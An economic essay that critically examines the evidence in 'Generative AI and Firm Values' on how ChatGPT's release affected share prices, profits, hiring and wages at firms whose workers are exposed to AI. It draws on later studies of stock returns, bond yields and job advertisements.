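Eisfeldt and colleagues use heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors in these regressions. These allow some firms' returns to be more volatile than others' but still treat the firms as independent, so the basic regression's t-statistic of 2.62 is probably too high. The t-statistics in the tests with product controls are probably too high as well, although comparing firms within industries removes some of the shared movement in returns.

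The portfolio results are better protected against shared movements in firms' returns. They combine all the firms into one AMH return a day, so any shared movement makes that return vary more from day to day. But this leaves only eleven observations, so a t-statistic needs to exceed about 2.2 instead of 2. The reported values of 3.5 to 4.8 are well above that.

The gain can also be compared with the portfolio's usual daily moves. The results for the weeks before and after the event imply that the AMH portfolio typically moved by about 0.4 percentage points a day. If daily moves are independent, they would usually add up to a gain or loss of about 1.4% over eleven days. The actual gain of almost 5% is about three and a half times as large, so ordinary noise is an unlikely explanation. However, the estimate of usual daily moves is uncertain because it comes from only four quiet weeks.

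In *Past is Prologue*, Cohn, Johnson, Liu and Wardlaw recommend a fuller version of this check: running the same regression on many earlier periods to see how unusual the event's coefficient is. Andrews and Farboodi do something similar for bonds by comparing the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. For the AMH portfolio, one could slide an eleven-day window across several years and count how often the gain reached 5%. Some of those windows would include Fed decisions and inflation reports, so the count would address both the problem with the standard errors and much of the worry about other news.

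### Expected profits or discount rates

A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they discount the same profits less heavily. Whelan asked which of the two had changed, and whether the change was lasting or temporary. He pointed to Pástor and Veronesi (2004), who show that uncertainty about a firm's future profitability can itself raise the firm's value.

Uncertainty about growth can raise a company's stock price because growth compounds. Suppose investors value a company at its yearly payout divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, the company is worth 20 times its payout. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the two values are about 14 and 33 times the payout, which average 24. The price rises by almost a fifth, although the average growth forecast is still 5%. ChatGPT plausibly made the future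 of firms with many office workers harder to predict, so some of their gain could have come from this added uncertainty.

Whelan advised the authors to look directly at what analysts expected. The authors already had some results of this kind, from comparing forecasts made from May to November 2022 with those made from December 2022 to May 2023. Analysts became more optimistic about exposed firms. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with an extra $0.11 in forecast earnings per share for 2023, or 2.6% of the average forecast, and with about 1 percentage point more in forecast long-term growth, although the growth estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

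These forecasts support the view that expected profits rose, but their pattern is odd for a new technology. Companies would need time to adopt AI and reorganize their staff, so the effect on earnings should grow from year to year. But the revision for 2024 is about half as large as the one for 2023, and the revisions for 2024 and 2025 are not statistically significant. Analysts may have been responding to something else that helped exposed firms in early 2023. Eisfeldt and colleagues calculated that the revisions imply a share price gain of 6.7% per standard deviation of exposure, four times the actual gain in the two weeks. The forecast revisions cover six months, including the release of GPT-4, so they cannot show what investors believed by December 14.

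Revenue forecasts did not change significantly, which "Generative AI and Firm Values" interprets as a sign that the profits would come from lower costs and not from new products. The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12% of annual revenue to a rise of about 19% per standard deviation of exposure.

Bonds show changes in discount rates more clearly than stocks do, because a government bond's payments are fixed. Andrews and Farboodi studied US Treasury yields around 30 release dates for major AI models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner. The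 pooled result is significant at the 5% level in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, after a correction for testing many bonds, but not in a window of 30. Andrews and Farboodi also found falling yields in an earlier version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Daniel Björkegren calls the average fall robust in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), but finds that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

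AI news can raise share prices without changing expected profits if it lowers long-term interest rates, but this effect is probably small. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate adds about 2% to the value of a company whose profits lie on average 20 years ahead, and about 3% if they lie 30 years ahead. The difference between the two companies is 1 percentage point, while the AMH gain was almost 5. Bond yields do not include the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares, so a larger change in discount rates is possible. Still, higher expected profits seem the more likely source of most of the gain.

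### Dessaint's puzzle about substitution

The share-price evidence for substitution comes from a regression that lets the effect of exposure vary with s, the share of a firm's exposure that comes from supplemental tasks:

effect of exposure on return = 0.380 − 1.937 × s

For a firm whose exposure comes only from core tasks, s is 0 and the effect is 0.380. The claim that core-task exposure has a 75% larger effect comes from comparing this figure with 0.216, the effect for overall exposure.

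Dessaint considered the opposite case, where s is 1. The effect is then about −1.56, so exposure through supplemental tasks lowers firm value. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's theory, in which AI that takes over supplemental tasks makes workers more productive. Such firms might gain less than those that cut staff, but Dessaint saw no clear reason for them to lose value.

The effect is negative even for real firms with an above-average share, though the figure for s = 1 is an extrapolation because no real firm is close to that share. The effect reaches zero at s = 0.380 ÷ 1.937, or about 20%, and the average firm's share is 20.5%.

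| Firm | Supplemental share of exposure | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical firm with core exposure only | 0% | 0.380 |
| 10th percentile | 13.4% | 0.120 |
| Median | 19.2% | 0.008 |
| Average | 20.5% | −0.017 |
| 90th percentile | 29.2% | −0.186 |

According to this equation, exposure had no effect on the typical firm's share price and lowered the share prices of almost half of all firms. The 75% figure is as much an extrapolation as Dessaint's −1.56, because it describes a firm with no supplemental exposure. At the 10th percentile, where exposure is unusually concentrated in core tasks, the implied effect is well below the overall estimate of 0.216.

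Part of the conflict may arise because the regression weights firms by market value, so a few very large companies could produce a strong average effect that most firms do not share. The supplemental share may also reflect something else, such as industry, since the equation for this test includes no industry controls. Workers or customers may capture the gains when AI assists employees, which could explain why shareholders gain nothing, but not why they lose.

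Analysts' forecasts fit the theory better than share prices do. In the same kind of regression for 2023 earnings forecasts, the estimated effect of exposure stays positive until supplemental tasks make up 52% of exposure, far above the share at most firms. So analysts expected exposure to raise earnings at nearly every firm, and by more where it came from core tasks. The share-price regression suggests that investors preferred core exposure to supplemental exposure, but it cannot support the stronger claim that substitution explains why the typical exposed firm gained.

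## Whether later stock prices and company results bore the paper out

If investors judged ChatGPT correctly in December 2022, the shares of exposed firms should have risen once relative to other shares and then kept the gain. Those firms' labor costs should then have fallen and their profits risen. The paper does not imply that exposed firms keep beating the market.

Long-run share prices are a poor test of whether the gain lasted. The AMH portfolio usually moved about 0.4 percentage points a day. If those moves were independent, they would add up to a typical gain or loss of about 9% over the 524 trading days to the end of 2024 (0.4 × √524). Swings of that size would make it hard to tell whether a 5% gain had lasted or disappeared. Company accounts and hiring records are more informative.

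Eisfeldt and colleagues found that the portfolio initially kept its gain after the two-week window. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed audience that it rose again when OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. A second rise based on the same scores would be good evidence for the paper if interest rates had not also been falling sharply. Silicon Valley Bank had failed four days earlier, and, as in December 2022, lower rates could have lifted exposed firms' stocks regardless of AI.

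### The 2023–24 rally

The S&P 500 returned 26% in 2023, but Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Disruptive Technology* (2024) calculates that it would have risen only 8% without the "Magnificent 7" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla). According to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI is not a bubble* (2023), 15 companies accounted for over 90% of the index's return in the first half of that year. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the bank's "early winners", including chip makers and cloud providers, returned roughly 60% in the first eight months of 2023.

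The seven leading companies' labor exposure scores average 0.37, barely above the 0.35 average for listed firms. Only Nvidia (0.468) and Microsoft (0.442) are in roughly the top tenth of all firms, and Tesla (0.283) is not far above the bottom tenth.

Nvidia's shares had returned more than 500% since the start of 2023 when Goldman Sachs' *AI infrastructure stocks poised to be next phase* (2024) appeared. The bank attributed the whole gain to growth in earnings, which came from selling chips, because the share price had hardly risen relative to profits.

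One such company can distort a comparison. The ten most exposed of the 100 largest US companies are IBM, Intuit, Qualcomm, Fiserv, Nvidia, S&P Global, Broadcom, Verizon, Microsoft and 3M. If Nvidia had risen 500% and the other nine had not moved, the ten would have gained 50% on average, or 57% when weighted by their market values in November 2022. Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom made up 76% of the group's value. The ten least exposed are restaurants, retailers and freight companies: Starbucks, McDonald's, Target, Walmart, Lowe's, TJX, Costco, Union Pacific, CSX and UPS. None of them is a major AI supplier, so any gap in returns between the two groups would largely reflect demand for chips and cloud services.

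A comparison of four technology companies shows no sign that the most exposed gained the most. The table shows price changes from November 22, 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's release, to the end of 2024. The companies' starting prices come from MarketWatch (2022), and the index level comes from a companion MarketWatch item.

| | Labor exposure | November 22, 2022 | December 31, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
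| IBM | 0.488 | $149.10 | $219.83 | +47% |
| Microsoft | 0.442 | $245.03 | $421.50 | +72% |
| Alphabet | 0.366 | $97.05 | $189.30 | +95% |
| Apple | 0.364 | $150.18 | $250.42 | +67% |
| S&P 500 | | 4,003.58 | 5,881.63 | +47% |

The share price of IBM, the most exposed of the 100 largest companies, matched the index, while that of Alphabet, whose exposure score was close to the average, nearly doubled. These figures leave out dividends, which were largest at IBM. Four companies are far too few to test the paper, and AI also affects what all four sell.

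### Firms that could save labor

Goldman Sachs also drew up a list of stocks that is closer to the paper's idea. According to Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Reveals Long-Term AI Portfolio*, the bank selected companies by how much of their wage bill AI could automate and by their labor costs relative to revenue. The bank estimated that widespread AI adoption could raise earnings per share by 72% at the median company on the list, compared with 19% at the median company in the Russell 1000 index.

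The AMH portfolio does not account for labor costs relative to revenue, which strongly affect how much a company's profit rises when it saves labor. Suppose a company earns a profit of 10% of revenue and can cut its labor costs by 5%. If those costs equal 40% of revenue, it saves 2% of revenue and its profit rises by a fifth. If they equal 10% of revenue, its profit rises by only a twentieth. An article on Goldman's stock screens carried by the broker Webull lists semiconductors among the industries with low labor costs relative to revenue and software among those with high ones. Chip makers with high exposure scores therefore had less to gain from saving labor than software companies with the same scores.

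Some evidence suggests that investors rewarded potential labor savings for a while. Goldman divided the AI rally into four phases, beginning with Nvidia and ending with companies that could gain most from higher labor productivity. In 2024 the bank reported that companies in each of the three later phases had beaten their industry groups over the previous six months. Comparing companies with their own industries removes much of the effect of the chip boom. But these new gains came about a year after ChatGPT's release, so they do not show that the gain of December 2022 lasted.

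Investors later became more wary. According to the Webull article, the market "appears to be treating high labor exposure as a risk factor" because AI can squeeze a company's margins as well as raise its productivity. Green, Li and Papanikolaou studied the launch of Cowork Plugins, add-ons for Anthropic's AI agent for office work. They found that companies whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch, according to a summary in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* by Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026).

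Such a fall can badly hurt companies with high labor exposure, because the tasks AI can do for a software or data company's staff are often similar to what its customers pay for. An accounting-software firm might need fewer programmers, but its customers might also need less accounting software. Eisfeldt and colleagues argued that incumbents would keep much of the benefit because their data are hard for new entrants to copy. Such data may protect a company like S&P Global better than one that mainly sells software, but an exposure score alone cannot distinguish between them.

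Investors looking for labor savings have also turned to companies with low scores. Tiger Brokers' *Goldman Sachs Unveils "Most Important Trade for 2026"* describes a portfolio of companies expected to become more productive through AI. The portfolio includes Starbucks, which has the lowest score of the 100 largest companies (0.119), and Yum Brands, which uses voice AI to take orders at Taco Bell drive-throughs. The 2023 scores were based on what a text-based model could do, so tools like voice ordering did little to raise restaurants' scores.

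### Exposure inferred from share prices

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measure firms' exposure from stock returns instead of by rating tasks. They build an index of AI use from weekly growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of global use. For each US stock, they then estimate how strongly its return moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market's movements, and call the result the firm's AI beta.

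Each week from March 2024 to March 2026, they sorted stocks into fifths by AI beta and recorded the next week's return. The top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 0.60% a week. The gap was still 0.35% when they controlled for semiconductor stocks in estimating the betas, so the chip rally does not explain all of it. Over the five days around a major developer's model release, high-beta firms gained 1.7% more than low-beta firms. After adjustment for common risk factors, the difference was 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level.

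Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski describe their results for model releases as similar to those of Eisfeldt and colleagues. In both studies some firms gain when a new model appears, but the firms that gain are largely different. When Borri's team translated AI betas into scores for occupations, existing exposure measures explained less than 2% of the variation in those scores, which implies a correlation below about 0.14. Retail had the most positive betas of any industry, yet half of the ten least exposed large companies in "Generative AI and Firm Values" are retailers.

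The two approaches also disagree about analytical work. An occupation with one standard deviation more non-routine analysis has a market-implied exposure 0.17 standard deviations lower, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such jobs higher scores. Occupations that involve more persuading, instructing and dealing with people have higher market-implied exposure. These occupational figures are indirect because they come from the firms and industries that employ each occupation. A sales job can therefore score well because retailers' shares rose, regardless of how AI affects sales work.

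The task ratings could have been accurate in 2022 despite the low correlation, because they measure what AI can do, while an AI beta measures how a share price moves when AI use grows. Investors may also have priced in the expected savings at exposed firms before 2024. But AI use that grew faster than expected should then have raised those firms' values further, and the AI betas show little sign of this. The betas are noisy because each is estimated from only 13 weekly returns, and the authors caution that OpenRouter's customers include an unusually large share of developers.

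European stocks also show a premium, but for a different kind of AI exposure. Irene Ferrari and colleagues at the European Central Bank (ECB) counted a company as exposed if it linked AI to its infrastructure, products or operations in an earnings call. In research the bank published on November 12, 2026, they found that the stocks of exposed companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index returned about 1.3 percentage points more per quarter than those of comparable companies in the same sector. The exposed companies' bonds also paid a spread over the benchmark that was about 0.05 percentage points lower, according to EconoTimes' *European firms with AI exposure earn higher stock returns, ECB finds*.

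About 75% of the calls that mentioned AI discussed new products or growth, and 50% discussed productivity, so this measure mixes product exposure with labor exposure. The measure also depends on what managers choose to say, and a company that is doing well may have more AI successes to describe. The ECB researchers reduce this problem by accounting for earnings surprises. Unlike the one-time revaluation in "Generative AI and Firm Values", a gain that recurs every quarter would require repeated good news or extra risk for which investors demand compensation.

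### Profits

Eisfeldt and colleagues tested directly for higher profits, using accounts up to the third quarter of 2024. After ChatGPT's release, a firm with one standard deviation more exposure earned extra gross profit equal to 0.13% of its assets per quarter (t = 2.2). Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods and services sold. In Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's data, the average US firm's gross profit is 24% of its assets a year, or about 6% a quarter, so the increase is roughly 2% of gross profit. That is close to the 1.7% rise in share price associated with the same difference in exposure during the two-week window.

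The split between core and supplemental tasks also works better for profits than for share prices. Where s is the supplemental share of a firm's exposure, the estimated effect of exposure on gross profitability is

effect = 6.087 − 24.678 × s

The effect of exposure on profits is zero when s is about 25%. At the average firm, where s is 20.5%, the effect is about 1.0, so exposure goes with higher profits. The matching equation for share prices gave an effect of about zero at the average firm.

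Replacing workers can explain only part of the profit gain, however. By the end of 2023, one standard deviation more exposure had reduced a firm's employment in highly exposed occupations by an average of 0.6%, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. A company that spends 40% of its revenue on wages, all of it in those occupations, would save 0.24% of revenue by employing 0.6% fewer people. If the company's yearly revenue equals its assets, the extra gross profit is 0.52% of revenue, more than twice the saving. The profit data run three quarters longer than the employment data, so later job cuts could explain some of the difference.

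Gross profit is also a poor measure of savings on office work. Replacing accountants, lawyers or human-resources staff would usually raise operating profit but not gross profit, because companies usually record their pay as overhead, which is not deducted in calculating gross profit. Dessaint put a question mark beside the finding that exposed firms earned more without selling more, and costs may have fallen for reasons other than AI. The paper's regression compares each firm with its own past and removes changes common to all firms, but it does not remove changes specific to an industry. A general recovery in technology companies' margins after 2022 could therefore appear as an effect of exposure.

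Surveys suggest that few companies had earned much from AI, so it is unlikely to have caused a broad rise in gross profit by late 2024. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites a McKinsey report from November 2025 in which 39% of companies reported a positive effect on operating earnings. It also cites a 2025 paper by a team at MIT, based largely on survey data, which found that 95% of companies investing in generative AI got no return. The two results differ widely, but even in McKinsey's, most companies did not report a gain three years after ChatGPT's release.

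### Hiring and wages

Job advertisements changed much more than employment. Besides the 8% fall for each standard deviation of an occupation's exposure, firms with more exposed workforces cut advertising for highly exposed jobs by 11% per standard deviation, in data that end in August 2023. Eisfeldt and colleagues worried that struggling technology firms might explain the fall, so they compared occupations within the same firm and month, and the fall remained. This comparison accounts for companies that cut all hiring, but not for those that had hired too many programmers and office staff during the pandemic and then cut back on those jobs.

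The evidence on pay is weaker. The paper's introduction reports that hourly wages fell by 0.6% per standard deviation of exposure, but the estimate in the results table is about 0.5% and not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.3% to a rise of 0.3%. Wages fall by an estimated 1.4% in occupations exposed only through core tasks and rise by about 1.8% in those exposed only through supplemental tasks. Both estimates are significant and in the directions the authors predicted, but they describe extreme cases, as most exposed occupations have a mix of tasks.

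Later research finds the clearest effects among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found weaker employment growth among young workers in exposed occupations, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues found a similar pattern at listed companies. They estimated how each company's share price moved with the use of AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. They then followed job advertisements after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025.

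Over the next six months, a company with one standard deviation more exposure to agents had 4.7% lower growth in job advertisements. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and the estimate for senior jobs was close to zero. Advertised wages did not fall. These results support the general idea that share prices can be used to identify companies that will need fewer new workers. However, exposure to agents alone explains less than 1% of the differences in advertising growth between companies.

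Job advertisements offer less support for the task scores. Occupational measures, including those of Eloundou and Webb, predicted changes in a company's advertisements poorly. Advertisements for jobs in the more exposed half of Eloundou's ranking did not respond significantly more to AI agents than those in the other half. Borri's team did not test the GPT-3.5 Turbo scores, but these use the same rubric as Eloundou's. One possible reason for the weak results is that the technology has changed. The rubric describes a chatbot of early 2023, whereas agents accounted for 8.5% of the text processed through OpenRouter in September 2025 and 77% a year later. Another possible reason is that the early fall in advertisements was partly caused by the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

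Total employment has changed little so far. At the Atlanta Fed in May 2026, Schubert said that researchers were mostly finding relatively small effects, perhaps because companies were still experimenting or because gains in some jobs offset losses in others. Schubert added that exposed firms do not necessarily hire less overall. Two ECB economists, Laura Lebastard and David Sondermann, studied how AI use and investment affect hiring and firing at European companies. Cyprus Mail summarized their main result in its headline, *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). Openings for junior staff could still have fallen, since a company can stop recruiting for years before its headcount falls by much.
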